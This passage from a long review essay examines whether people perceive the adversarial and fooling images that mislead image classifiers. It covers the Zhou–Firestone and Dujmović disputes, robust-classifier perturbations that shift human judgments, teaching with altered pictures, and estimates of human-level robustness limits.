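where C(48, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* images out of 48. This gives 36.4% for no matches and 37.2% for one, which leaves 26.4% for two or more. Adding half of the 37.2% brings the total to 45%. Nearly half of a group that never saw the pictures would therefore count as agreeing with the machine.

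The measure can also be close to 100% when agreement is weak. If every participant had a 10% chance of matching the machine on each image, about 98% of them would count as above chance. The measure also depends on the number of images. In the digit task, each person judged 100 images. If everyone had a 16% chance of a match on each one, about 89% of participants, the share Zhou and Firestone found, would finish above the chance rate of 11.1%. With only ten images, that share would be about 49%.

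A stricter count requires each person's score to be reliably above chance on its own. In the experiment with two labels, this takes about 32 matches out of 48. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* found that 81.2% of participants and 85.4% of images passed this test, compared with 98% and 94% in the original count.

Firestone, a named reviewer of Dujmović and colleagues' paper, defended the original measure in comments that the journal eLife published with the paper. He compared the dispute to a trial of a diet that someone has called totally ineffective. If 95% of dieters lose weight, the claim is false, even if most of them lose very little. But an average weight loss could come from a few people who lost a great deal while the rest gained a little. He and Zhou had set out to refute the words "totally unrecognizable", and counting the people who scored above chance is sensible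 for that purpose. The reviewers asked Dujmović and colleagues to tone down their criticism, including the phrase "statistically unsound".

His defence works for that narrow claim. But Zhou and Firestone also wrote of "surprisingly universal agreement with the machine's choices", and a reader could easily take 90% to mean that people gave the machine's answer nine times out of ten. Average agreement is the better measure of how alike people and networks are, ideally reported with how often people agree with one another. Reznik and colleagues report both for a recent set of robust classifiers. The models matched individual people on 67.3% of two-way choices, while people matched each other on 81.3%.

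### The effect of the wrong labels on offer

The average still depends on which other labels people can choose from. Dujmović and colleagues took ten of the 48 fooling images and gave 200 people four labels for each. For half of the participants, the three wrong labels were chosen at random from the original set. For the other half, the researchers picked wrong labels that shared some visible feature with the image. For example, they picked "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for an image of a fluorescent orange curve that the network classifies as a volcano.

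With random alternatives, people chose the machine's label 49.8% of the time. With competing alternatives, they chose it 28.5% of the time, slightly but reliably above the 25% expected from guessing. The network had assigned its label more than 99% confidence with all 999 alternatives available.

Dujmović and colleagues conclude that people make educated guesses, using colour or curvature to rule out some of the labels. If such clues ruled out half of all randomly chosen wrong labels and people guessed among the remaining labels, they would score 75% with one random alternative, close to the 74% that Zhou and Firestone observed. With 48 labels, they would be choosing among about 24 and would score about 4%. People actually scored 10%, so they must have had better clues for at least some images.

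The results for individual images support the same conclusion. A few of the 48 look like their target, such as the "chainlink fence", and most people labelled these as the machine did. Others have features that fit several labels, such as the repeated rectangles of the "computer keyboard". For 21 images, people agreed with the machine no more often than expected by chance. In the version that asked people to guess the machine's answer, their most popular label differed from the machine's for 75% of the images. Zhou and Firestone had given a more favourable figure from the same answers, reporting that the machine's label was among people's five most popular choices for 63% of the images, compared with 10.4% for guessing.

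Both ways of choosing the alternative labels can bias the result. Random alternatives are often absurd, which makes weak agreement look stronger. Choosing competing labels can make real agreement look weaker, because a researcher who searches a thousand labels for the most tempting alternatives will usually find some. The machine's second choice is a less arbitrary alternative, and when it was used, people still picked the machine's first choice 61.6% of the time. Dujmović and colleagues object that the network is so confident in its first choice that its second may not be the label that tempts people most.

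### Images on which agreement disappears

Nguyen and colleagues had made five fooling images for each category, and Zhou and Firestone had used one of them. In their other experiments, Dujmović and colleagues asked a separate group of 100 people to pick the most and least typical of the five for each of ten categories. New participants then chose the networks' labels well above chance for the most typical images and reliably below chance for the least typical, although the networks were equally confident about both. Selecting images by typicality guaranteed some difference, but the result still counts against the idea that a network has learned humanlike concepts. If it had a humanlike concept of a penguin, every image it confidently classifies as a penguin ought to look at least a little like one.

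Given ten labels to choose from, participants chose the same label as the machine for about 26% of the ImageNet images. Their match rate was barely above the 10% expected by chance for indirectly encoded digits, and at chance for directly encoded ones.

The researchers also made new static images for ImageNet networks. They started from random pixels and followed the gradient until AlexNet or ResNet-18 was more than 99% confident. Participants saw three of these images and picked the one that matched a category, with photographs to guide them. They scored at chance, and no single image did reliably better. Zhou and Firestone had found agreement above chance with static images in a similar task, but an evolutionary algorithm had produced those images, and Zhou and Firestone point out that a small central "object" is visible in each on very close inspection. Whether people can find meaning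 in static therefore seems to depend on how the attacker makes it.

Reviewers objected that a second network might do no better than people on images made to fool the first. Dujmović and colleagues responded by testing people on 20 fooling images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled alike, with a median confidence of 93%. People matched the networks well above chance when the alternative labels were random, but slightly below chance when they were competing labels. Two people agreed with each other more often than a person agreed with a network.

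This is the best evidence for Dujmović and colleagues' position because it compares people with networks that weren't used to make the image. However, two design choices favoured a low score. The lead author removed images that were simply good pictures of their category. The researchers also chose the competing labels with the help of labels that 20 people had suggested for each image, so the options were likely to include the answer people found most natural.

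### What each side can still claim

Zhou and Firestone's results and the reanalysis both support their claim that many fooling images contain visible clues to the machine's label. Nguyen agreed, in a message to them that Firestone quotes in his review, that "totally unrecognizable" might have been an overstatement. The evidence does not show that people generally see the labelled object in these images, and Zhou and Firestone concede that participants probably did not recognise most of them in the ordinary sense.

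Dujmović and colleagues' data support the claims that agreement between people and the networks is low on average, differs greatly between images and almost vanishes when the alternative labels share the image's obvious features. Their broader conclusion, that people and these networks classify objects in "fundamentally different ways", goes further than the data. A network that relied on the same clues as people but weighted them differently, or that had no way to reject all the labels, might produce much the same results.

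The two sides also make different predictions about new images. Zhou and Firestone's "knowable noise" conjecture is that an attack will tend to produce images that people judge to resemble the target if it makes visible changes, works across systems and fools a classifier that is as accurate as people on ordinary pictures. People performed at chance on the new static images, but this doesn't refute the conjecture, since Dujmović and colleagues made each image for a single network. The images that fooled ten networks are a fairer test, and whether people matched those to the target depended on the alternatives they were offered. Both sides could cite that result as support, because the conjecture does not specify what people should compare the target with.

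### Whether poor eyesight explains the failures

Zhou and Firestone also suggest that people cannot decipher some images because they can't see the relevant detail. A network receives exact pixel values, while a person looks at a screen through an imperfect eye. Some perturbations are too small to change any value that an ordinary monitor displays, so no viewer could respond to them, even if the rest of the human visual system were very similar to a network.

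This is a good reason not to read much into people's failure to see a gibbon in the altered panda, but it does not explain most of the results with fooling images. Features such as the fluorescent curve are easy to see, yet when the other labels shared those features, people chose the machine's label only slightly more often than chance across the ten images. Dujmović and colleagues add that the same algorithm produced both the typical and the untypical penguins, and that there is no reason to think the network used invisible detail only in the untypical ones. They also cite attacks that make easily visible changes, altering an object's colour or turning it to an unusual angle. In such cases, people see the features that influence the network but disregard them.

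Eyesight might matter more for the static images because their patterns are much finer. Researchers could test this by enlarging or blurring the images, or by attacking a network that receives a suitably blurred picture. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, cites the blurring "retinal layer" of Elsayed and colleagues as a success for this approach, because their altered cat also looked like a dog to people. But the 2023 follow-up found no reliably strong benefit from that layer, so the larger perturbations and the joint attack on ten networks may be the main reasons people saw a dog.

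### What people can do and what a task lets them show

The argument about eyesight relies on a distinction that Firestone borrows from linguistics and developmental psychology, between competence, which is what a person, animal or machine knows or can do in principle, and performance, which is what it does in a particular test. For example, babies drop their toys as though they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. They may drop toys only because they can't yet control their hands.

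Firestone argues that a fair comparison should allow for such limits, either by giving both sides the same ones or by adapting the task to each. AlexNet is limited to 1,000 labels, so it can't describe a picture as "vertical bars above a swirl", as a person might. Its softmax step divides 100% among those labels, so 99% confidence in "crossword puzzle" means that this label fits far better than the other 999, not that the picture is a good crossword puzzle. People can say that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking that it is one, but AlexNet's output can't make that distinction. Zhou and Firestone imposed the same limit on people by making them choose from a list.

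In *Can you hear me now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2020) applied the idea to sound. Earlier researchers had distorted voice commands so that a speech-recognition program still recognized them, but none of their listeners could write down the words. Lepori and Firestone made recordings by the same method and gave people easier tasks. Listeners could tell the distorted speech from the same clip played backwards, complete familiar phrases and answer simple sums, so they understood more than the transcription test had shown.

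A sensitive test can show that people pick up some of the information in a stimulus, but not that they normally use it or that a machine uses it in the same way. An easy test can also overstate what people know, as happened with the random labels. Dujmović and colleagues' participants also chose from a list, so free answers don't explain why their agreement fell when the alternatives changed. Firestone's distinction accounts well for the gap between "I see stripes" and "crossword puzzle", but less well for the gap between 49.8% and 28.5%.

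### Recognisable shapes hidden in perturbations

Fooling images are strong patterns that fill the whole picture. The faint perturbations that attackers add to photographs usually look like noise. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) suspected that these perturbations also contain recognisable shapes. They reasoned that each network's gradient is noisy and that each network has learned only some of an object's useful features, so averaging the perturbations from many networks should cancel the noise and combine the partial features.

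They used 270 networks and gave each one ten copies of a photograph with slightly different random noise. The average over *m* networks and *n* copies is

V(x) = (1/*mn*) × Σᵢ Σⱼ Vᵢ(x + Nᵢⱼ),

where Vᵢ is the perturbation made with network *i* and Nᵢⱼ is the noise added to copy *j*. Each final pattern therefore combined 2,700 perturbations. If the noise were independent from one network to the next, averaging 270 of them would reduce it by a factor of √270, or about 16, while anything they had in common would keep its full strength.

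The averaged patterns contained outlines, such as the shape of a shark or a frog. Menn and colleagues increased the contrast and showed the patterns to people without the photographs. Choosing from 20 categories, participants named the object in the original photograph 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. The 80.7% leaves out the best and worst scorer for each set of patterns. The researchers did not ask people to label the perturbations from a single network. However, they tested a network that had not helped to make the perturbations, and it scored at chance on the single-network ones and labeled 56% of the averaged ones correctly.

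The correct answer in this test was the object actually in the photograph. The attacks were untargeted, and the averaged pattern resembled a negative of the object. Adding this pattern to the photograph lowers the contrast of the object's important features, an effect Menn and colleagues call masking. This is consistent with the suspicion that some of the errors in the brief-display experiment occurred because the correct animal's features were weakened. Masking gives no reason to expect people to see any particular wrong animal.

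Targeted attacks sometimes added features of the new category. When the researchers altered an image of a hen to make networks label it "cock", the averaged pattern enlarged and reddened its crest. A Siamese cat altered towards "tiger" gained orange fur and clearer stripes. But the researchers chose closely related animals for these examples because networks change a car into a snake in so many different ways that the features tend to cancel out when averaged. They reported no test of whether people would name the target category.

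The averaged patterns were also much better at fooling networks. When every pixel value was shifted by about 5 levels out of 255, they cut the accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 13.2%, while perturbations from a single network cut it to 63.3%. Changing only the area inside the object's outline reduced accuracy to between 32% and 37%, while changing only the background left it between 61% and 69%, even though the background was larger. Menn and colleagues take this as evidence that recognisable features cause much of the drop in accuracy. However, they counted everything inside the outline as recognisable, and any disturbance there would probably reduce accuracy more than one in the background.

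Later work supports, mostly through examples, the link between fooling many networks and producing changes that people can recognise. *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) shows examples of perturbations that look more like their targets as more networks are attacked. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) obtains recognisable changes from a single classifier that combines several resolutions of the same picture. Simple gradient steps against this classifier turn a plain grey image into pictures that people can identify.

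*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) looks at successful attacks on a classifier of this kind that change each pixel value by at most 8 levels, a common limit. One turns a house into a road and another turns the sea into a mountain. According to the note, such changes "not infrequently" affected what people saw in similar ways. This was an informal observation, without a controlled test on viewers.

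## Changes made with robust classifiers

Gaziv and colleagues ran a controlled test on viewers, using classifiers made robust in the usual way, by training on adversarial examples. Perturbations from the best of these classifiers changed most of the viewers' answers, while those from a standard ResNet-50 had hardly any effect.

### Why the changes look like parts of the target

Standard and robust classifiers rely on different clues. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows how this can happen in an invented task. Each example belongs to class +1 or −1 and has one strong clue and *d* weak ones. The strong clue equals the correct class 95% of the time and the opposite class otherwise. Each weak clue is a random number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred a tiny distance η from zero on the side of the correct class.

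If *d* = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak clue points to the right class only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and a classifier that uses the average is right 99.9% of the time. Training for accuracy alone therefore favours the weak clues.

An attacker who may shift every number by 0.06 can move the centre of that average from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes the classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift only moves the strong clue from 1 to 0.94, so its sign stays the same. A classifier that relies on the strong clue is right 95% of the time, but an attacker has to move that clue by more than 1 to reverse the answer. Tsipras and colleagues prove that in this task, any classifier with 99% accuracy on unaltered examples is right on at most 19% of attacked ones.

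In a photograph, the weak clues would be faint regularities spread over thousands of pixels. Changing them all slightly looks like noise to a person. Adversarial training makes a network depend less on these clues, so an attacker has to change something larger that people can also see and use, such as stripes, colours or outlines.

Researchers build in some of this likeness to human vision through their choice of training. Tsipras and colleagues note that adversarial training makes a network ignore changes that people are also expected to ignore. This training does not guarantee that larger changes will make sense to people, so Gaziv and colleagues' results were not certain in advance.

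Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used the effect to make pictures. They began with a random blur that had the average colours and layout of a category, then followed the gradient to raise a robust classifier's score for that category, which turned the blur into a recognisable object. The same procedure filled in missing parts of photographs, gave horses zebra stripes and turned rough sketches of animals into more realistic pictures. The classifier that produced the ImageNet pictures correctly classified only 45% of ordinary photographs.

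Santurkar and colleagues judged these pictures by eye and by automatic scores, which disagreed. The pictures scored 259 on the Inception Score, which is higher when another network labels pictures confidently, against 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time. They did much worse on a measure of statistical similarity to real photographs (36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4, where lower is better). The researchers explain that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which may also raise the confidence of the network that does the scoring. They also found that a network trained on too simple a task may learn little about the object. For example, one robust classifier of horses and zebras relied on backgrounds.

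The effect also occurs without adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found it with randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by combining its predictions for many noisy copies of a picture.

### What viewers reported

Gaziv and colleagues used four versions of ResNet-50 to guide changes to photographs. One was a standard classifier, and the other three had gone through adversarial training with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. For each starting photograph, they made one untargeted change and eight targeted ones, one towards each of the other categories.

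The researchers recruited 119 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. After each picture, participants had unlimited time to press one of nine buttons: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect. The buttons changed places on every trial. Some trials showed a plain circle or triangle so that the researchers could estimate how often each person answered without paying attention and correct for it. If a person pressed a random button on 10% of trials, an observed rate of 55% would be corrected to 60%.

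With the guide trained at a budget of 3 and a perturbation of length 30, about 90% of answers to the untargeted images did not name the original animal. With targeted images, people chose the intended animal about 60% of the time. Random guessing would give 11%, and this comparison understates the effect because someone who clearly sees a dog will almost never press "crab". With the standard classifier's images, people chose the target less than 10% of the time.

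People could have chosen the correct answer, which was one of the nine buttons, so the perturbations made with the robust classifier overrode the object in the photograph. Perturbations made with standard classifiers seldom do this. The result does not show whether people were deceived or correctly described a picture that had really changed.

The researchers also mixed each starting photograph with a real photograph of the target animal, and scaled the change down to the same length. They put the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs at about 130, so a length of 30 corresponds to a mixture of roughly 77% original and 23% target. Mixing had no effect on people's choices at budgets up to 30, so the changes made with the guide must have been much more effective than adding a faint image of the target.

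The guide's effect on people depended on how much adversarial training it had. The guide trained at a budget of 1 had much less effect than the other two. Getting people to choose the target more than 10% of the time took a change of length about 9 with the guide trained at 3, and 11 with the one trained at 10. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) likewise finds that gradients match human perception best at an intermediate level of robustness. Only three training budgets were tested, so the best value for shifting people's answers remains uncertain.

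Showing the untargeted images for anywhere from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the effect probably doesn't depend on a hurried first impression. However, people usually have much longer than 800 milliseconds to look at a photograph.

To compare people fairly with machines, the researchers tested the images on a sister model, a network with the same design and training as the guide but different random starting weights. The perturbation had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as it disrupted the sister model. Gaziv and colleagues conclude that adversarial training has closed most, but not all, of the gap between people and networks. But a sister model is an especially easy target because it shares the guide's design and training data. A robust classifier of a different design might also have needed larger changes, which would make people look less unusual.

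People and robust classifiers can agree on these images but disagree on others. When Reznik and colleagues made images on which robust classifiers would disagree with one another, each classifier predicted people's choices about as well as a coin toss on the images designed to target it.

### Other starting pictures and blended targets

So far, all the starting photographs came from the collection that the guides had learned from. Gaziv and colleagues repeated the targeted test with other starting points, using the guide trained at 3 and changes of length 30.

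| Starting picture | People choosing the target |
|---|---|
| Photographs from the original collection | 60% |
| Photographs of the same nine kinds of animal from elsewhere | 51% |
| Arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media | 55% |
| Random noise | 70% |

The two middle rows show that the effect does not depend on familiar photographs. The noise result is harder to interpret. Noise contains no object to compete with the target, so a few suggestive shapes may be enough for people to choose one of the nine buttons. The researchers say the images were often unconvincing for some targets.

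They also tried nine new animal categories that the guide had no output for. They ran 60 photographs of each animal through the guide, averaged its internal responses, and altered the starting picture until it produced a similar response. This works because, as *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) reports, altering one picture so that a robust network's internal response to it moves closer to its response to another tends to bring out the other picture's visible features. People still chose the intended animals well above chance, though less often on average than in the main experiment.

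In another test, the researchers changed images to look like two animals at once: frog and bird, frog and insect, primate and crab, or primate and fish. Success meant that half of the answers named one animal and half named the other. The results were imperfect, but the answers often shifted towards both animals. Blends of three animals were much harder to produce within the same budget.

An even split between "frog" and "bird" could mean that everyone saw a hybrid, that half the viewers saw each animal, or that some pictures looked like frogs and others like birds. Each person could press only one button, so the totals don't distinguish these cases. Gaziv and colleagues point out that the blended pictures did not just place the two animals side by side, but they base this on the images, not on viewers' responses. Asking viewers to rate how strongly they saw each animal would have been more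 informative.

They call such nearby images "wormholes", because a small change to one photograph leads to a very different category. They do not claim that every photograph has a wormhole to every category. Some images had answers from as few as two people, so the averages are much more reliable than the result for any one picture.

### How small is a perturbation of length 30?

On the pixel scale that Gaziv and colleagues used, the greatest possible distance between two pictures is about 388. A length of 30 is 7.7% of that, or a root-mean-square change of about 20 levels out of 255. (The root mean square is the square root of the average squared change.)

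The earlier studies instead set L-infinity limits. The root-mean-square change can't exceed an L-infinity limit, so the experiments can be compared on one scale.

| Experiment | Largest root-mean-square change (levels out of 255) | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|
| Paired pictures, Veerabadran and colleagues | 2 to 16 | They chose the predicted picture about 55% of the time, against 50% by chance |
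| Brief displays, Elsayed and colleagues | 32 | They made 4 to 9 percentage points more errors than with flipped perturbations |
| Nine choices, standard guide, Gaziv and colleagues | 20 | Almost none |
| Nine choices, best robust guide, Gaziv and colleagues | 20 | About 90% of answers no longer named the original animal |

Elsayed and colleagues thus allowed a larger average change than Gaziv and colleagues and gave viewers less time. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but larger changes clearly don't explain why the images made with robust classifiers were so effective.

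An L2 limit lets an attacker concentrate the change in part of the picture. If a perturbation of length 30 covers only a tenth of the picture, the root-mean-square change in that area can be 62 levels. A perturbation of that length could also turn a black square 17 pixels wide pure white. Gaziv and colleagues also made targeted images under an L-infinity limit and judged by eye that the effects were comparable, so this freedom is probably not the main explanation. They did not report testing those images on viewers.

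They call the change small because a length of 30 is less than a quarter of the typical distance between photographs, and because random noise of that length does not stop people from recognising the object. But noise is a weak test, because in a space of 150,528 dimensions a random change typically has only about 1/388 of its length in any one chosen direction. Noise of length 30 therefore moves a picture by about 0.08 along a direction that matters to the viewer, while a guided change can move it by up to 30. People can therefore be largely unaffected by noise and still be sensitive to a few particular changes of the same length.

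The perturbation is small compared with the distance between photographs, but people can easily see an average change of 20 levels, and the guide's method works by adding features that people recognise. The perturbation is also ten times as long as those the best guide was trained to resist, and it is not small compared with the budgets usual in machine-learning research.

### Using altered pictures to teach

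The method an attacker uses to lower the correct category's score can also raise it. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, including Gaziv and DiCarlo, 2024) tested whether this makes pictures easier to recognise. Sixty-two people saw animal photographs for 17 milliseconds each and chose from 16 possible answers. Accuracy rose from 75% on the original photographs to 84% on versions altered with an L2 budget of 20. Three standard tools that adjust lighting and contrast changed the pixels more but did not significantly help.

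The robust network's score for the correct animal also predicted which photographs people would find hard. In a random pair of one correct and one wrong answer from people, the photograph that was answered correctly has the higher score 72% of the time.

Talbot and colleagues combined the two findings in a short course for beginners. Participants learned to sort pictures of four moth species, four kinds of skin lesion, or two kinds of colon tissue. The course had eight blocks, with a total of 128 practice trials with feedback. The first block used only the easiest 10% of pictures, altered with a budget of 8. The researchers then raised the difficulty limit and halved the budget from block to block, so that the last two blocks used unaltered pictures. A final test of 40 trials used only unaltered pictures, chosen at random.

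The paper reports gains of 33% to 72%, but these are gains in the margin above chance. On skin lesions, accuracy rose from 38% to 47%, and guessing would give 25%. The margin therefore grew from about 13 points to 22, which is the 72% gain before rounding. Practice also took 20% to 23% less time. The researchers then separated the parts of the course for two of the tasks:

| Practice pictures | Moths, test accuracy | Skin lesions, test accuracy |
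|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 38% |
| Altered, with changes shrinking over time | 58% | 45% |
| Altered, in shuffled order | 53% | 39% |
| Unaltered but easier, getting harder over time | 49% | 44% |
| Unaltered but easier, in shuffled order | 58% | 45% |
| Full course | 60% | 47% |

Altering the pictures was enough to improve learning. Showing easier photographs in shuffled order worked equally well, and the full course was not significantly more accurate than either method alone. A teacher with plenty of good examples may therefore gain little from altered ones beyond saving some time.

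People who practised on altered moths became better at sorting unaltered ones, so they must have learned something true of the real insects. For example, the network enlarged the distinctive wing spots of one species. This suggests that people and the network can use some of the same features. However, people would not need to process images as the network does to learn from the enlarged spots, just as they would not need to if a teacher pointed the spots out.

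Talbot and colleagues advise against medical use without more research. Strong alterations made harmless moles look like smooth, uniform blobs, which hides how much real moles vary. The skin photographs came mostly from people with pale skin. A network trained on them might exaggerate how melanoma looks on pale skin, and doctors who learned from its images might miss melanoma on darker skin. The participants were beginners recruited online and took the test straight after practice, so the study does not show whether medical students would benefit or how long the learning lasts.

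### Photographs that change an impression

People could also use the method to mislead. Elsayed and colleagues warned in 2018 that someone might try to influence an election by altering a politician's photograph to make them look unusually trustworthy or untrustworthy. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the concern in 2023. They noted that their results suggest an attack could make a politician look slightly more like a cat, but leave open whether one could change an impression such as trustworthiness. They worried mainly that a program could automatically apply a weak effect to a very large number of pictures.

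As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have used a classifier to compute a small perturbation for a politician's photograph and then measured whether viewers trusted the person more or less. The closest studies each leave out part of this test.

Robinson, Blais and colleagues (2014), in *The dual nature of the human face*, changed how trustworthy faces looked without using a neural network. They showed 50 people faces with only random patches visible, at several levels of detail, and compared the trustworthiness ratings with those for the whole faces. This gave a map of the areas that raised trust when visible, mainly the eyes and mouth. They then used the map to strengthen or weaken the contrast of those areas in photographs of real faces. Twenty new viewers rated the strengthened versions as more trustworthy than the originals and the weakened versions as less trustworthy.

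In effect, the researchers fitted a simple model to people's judgments and used it to alter pictures, but they applied the same map to every face instead of calculating a separate one for each photograph. They also applied it to a portrait of Barack Obama and suggested that campaigns could use the method, but they did not ask viewers to rate that portrait. People who already have an opinion of a politician might respond less than people judging a stranger.

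*Subjective Face Transform using Human First Impressions* (Roygaga, Krinsky and colleagues, 2023) used a neural network to predict how trustworthy a face would look and an image generator, also a neural network, to redraw the face so that this prediction rose or fell. In a study with 54 participants, most viewers of a pair saw the intended change for 52% of pairs based on real photographs. Most saw the opposite change for 24%, and most saw no difference for 10%. The edits were not limited to small pixel changes and could alter a person's apparent age or hairstyle, so they are closer to retouching than to a subtle perturbation.

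Models can also guide edits that change how a picture makes people feel. *Regressor-Guided Image Editing Shifts Emotion and Disengagement Timing in Social Media* (2025) used predictions of emotional response to make photographs calmer, and tested the edited versions on 56 people.

The individual steps of the attack therefore look feasible, but its strength is unknown. Gaziv and colleagues found large effects for kinds of animal, whose visible features a classifier can learn from many labelled photographs. Trustworthiness has no correct label, and viewers disagree about it. A direct test could use the paired-picture design, showing viewers two versions of one portrait, altered in opposite directions, and asking some which person looks more trustworthy and others which looks less so. Researchers would also need to compare the method with ordinary retouching to find out whether it adds to the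 existing risk.

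## Whether the viewer was fooled or the picture changed

If someone alters a photograph of a cat until everyone sees a dog, the viewers are wrong only if the right answer is still "cat". Otherwise, the picture has changed and they have described it correctly. The same doubt applies to a neural network that answers "dog".

### Four standards applied to one picture

Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a cat that is labeled "cat" in a collection. Ten people look at the altered picture for as long as they like. Seven call it a dog and three call it a cat. A standard classifier also labels it "dog", but a robust classifier labels it "cat".

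| Standard of truth | Right answer | Who is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label of the starting image | Cat | Seven people and the standard classifier |
| Judgement of a viewer with unlimited time | Dog for seven viewers, cat for three | No viewer; one of the classifiers, depending on whose judgement counts |
| Majority of viewers | Dog | Three people and the robust classifier |
| Object in front of the camera | Cat | Seven people and the standard classifier |

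Robustness tests use the label an image had before it was altered as the correct answer. That label usually matches the object photographed, but a careless labeller can mislabel it, and an image made from random noise has no original label or photographed object.

Elsayed and colleagues point out that an altered image probably no longer matches a photograph of any real scene. This makes its real category hard to determine, even though the object in front of the camera sounds like the most objective standard. They contrast this with whether a number is prime, which doesn't depend on what people think. The altered cat could be labeled as the animal originally photographed or the animal it now looks like. A driver relying on a camera to avoid the cat needs the first label, while someone searching for pictures of dogs cares about the second.

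A majority standard needs a rule for when viewers disagree. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) accept a new label if at least 70% of viewers agree on it. They also allow for pictures that have no right label because people can't recognise anything in them.

### Why more time settles only some cases

Elsayed and colleagues count the original image's label as the correct answer. They argue that their perturbations were too small to change the true category, since people with unlimited time generally still saw the original object. On this view, hurried viewers who called a spider a snake were fooled, because they would have seen the spider if they had looked longer.

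Their evidence for this was mostly informal. They invite readers to check the printed examples, and after the experiment they emailed 13 participants to ask about one altered spider. In the later online test, which had no time limit, people misjudged relatively few of the altered cats and dogs, which broadly supports their view.

The argument doesn't cover pictures that still look like the wrong animal after a long look. These include the altered cat that made the 2018 study famous and probably many of the pictures made with robust classifiers. If unhurried viewers decide what the right answer is, no experiment could show that they had been fooled. Elsayed and colleagues recognise this problem and write that future work on people with unlimited time will need a better source of truth than human labels.

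### People's answers to the images a robust network misread

The choice of standard also affects how far the best networks seem to lag behind people. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten categories, such as horse, ship and frog. They trained a robust network and ran AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on the 10,000 test pictures, allowing each colour value in a pixel to change by up to 8 levels out of 255. The network still gave the original label for 73.71% of the pictures, a record at the time, and mislabelled the other 2,629.

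Three members of the research team then classified all 2,629 altered pictures, working at home or in the office over several days. They chose a category for each picture and marked their confidence as low or high, then did the same for the clean versions. The researchers used GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that accepts images, as a fourth judge.

On average, people did 25% worse on the altered pictures than on the clean ones. The published figures imply that people matched the starting label on about 64% of the altered pictures, while GPT-4 matched it on 44%. Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the starting label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. They counted the remaining 727 pictures, 28% of those the network had misread, as invalid.

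Of the invalid pictures, 39% were classed as deceptive, meaning that the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. That is about 280 pictures, just under 3% of the full test set. The rest were ambiguous, with no clear object. The deceptive pictures are better evidence of a similarity between people and the network, because ordinary damage to a picture would not usually lead both to the same wrong category.

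The rule for validity favors the starting label. If three judges call an altered picture of a horse a dog and one person confidently calls it a horse, it counts as a valid picture of a horse. A majority standard would reject it, and probably many others.

### How high a robustness score can go

If people had given the starting label for all 7,371 pictures that the network got right, their average score on the full set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that a network with human-level vision could not score 100% on this test, because some of the pictures no longer match their labels. Removing the invalid pictures raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

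The human estimate is rough. People make mistakes even on clean pictures this small, so they would probably have missed some of the 7,371. All three judges also worked on the project. The attack targeted one network, so attacking another would produce different pictures and perhaps a different share of invalid ones.

The researchers reached a similar limit without using people's answers. They trained networks of many sizes and fitted their error with the formula

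L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where L is the loss (the penalty that training reduces), N is the number of weights in the network, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are fitted constants. As N and D grow without limit, only E remains. For artificial training pictures of perfect quality, E came to 0.48. The researchers converted loss to accuracy with a fitted line, 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L, which gives about 90%. However, another of their formulas puts E at 0.52, which the same line converts to about 87%, so the close match with the human estimate may be partly luck.

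Robustness scores have risen since 2024. *DIGN* (2026) reports 76.11% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% for a randomized network, under a version of AutoAttack designed for such networks. Both scores are about 14 points below the human estimate.

Public rankings can differ on which network is most robust because they treat attacks differently. RobustBench, a widely used leaderboard, ranks networks by their lowest accuracy under any known attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), published in June, still lists the 2024 network as first on RobustBench. A modified version called MeanSparse scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, and Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, names it the most robust on that basis. RobustBench places it second because an attack adapted to its design reduced its accuracy to 73.10%.

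The 90% limit applies only to networks that classify pictures as people do. A network could score higher by still answering "horse" after the picture has come to look like a dog.

### Networks that ignore changes people can see

Tramèr and colleagues call this failure excessive invariance. It is the reverse of the usual adversarial example, because a change within the budget leads people to label the picture differently while the network keeps the old label.

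The researchers studied handwritten digits because these were the only pictures on which networks had become strongly robust. To change an 8 into a 3, their program searched the training data for the nearest 3, allowing small shifts and rotations, and compared the two pictures. One version of the attack changed only the groups of differing pixels needed to make the 8 look like a 3, about 26 pixels on average when it succeeded. Another version could alter every pixel by up to 0.3 or 0.4, on a scale where blank paper is 0 and full ink is 1. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the same limits.

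Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered. They labeled 98 of the 100 unaltered digits used in the study unanimously. The table shows how often the automatic attacks changed people's labels, and how often networks then gave the same new label.

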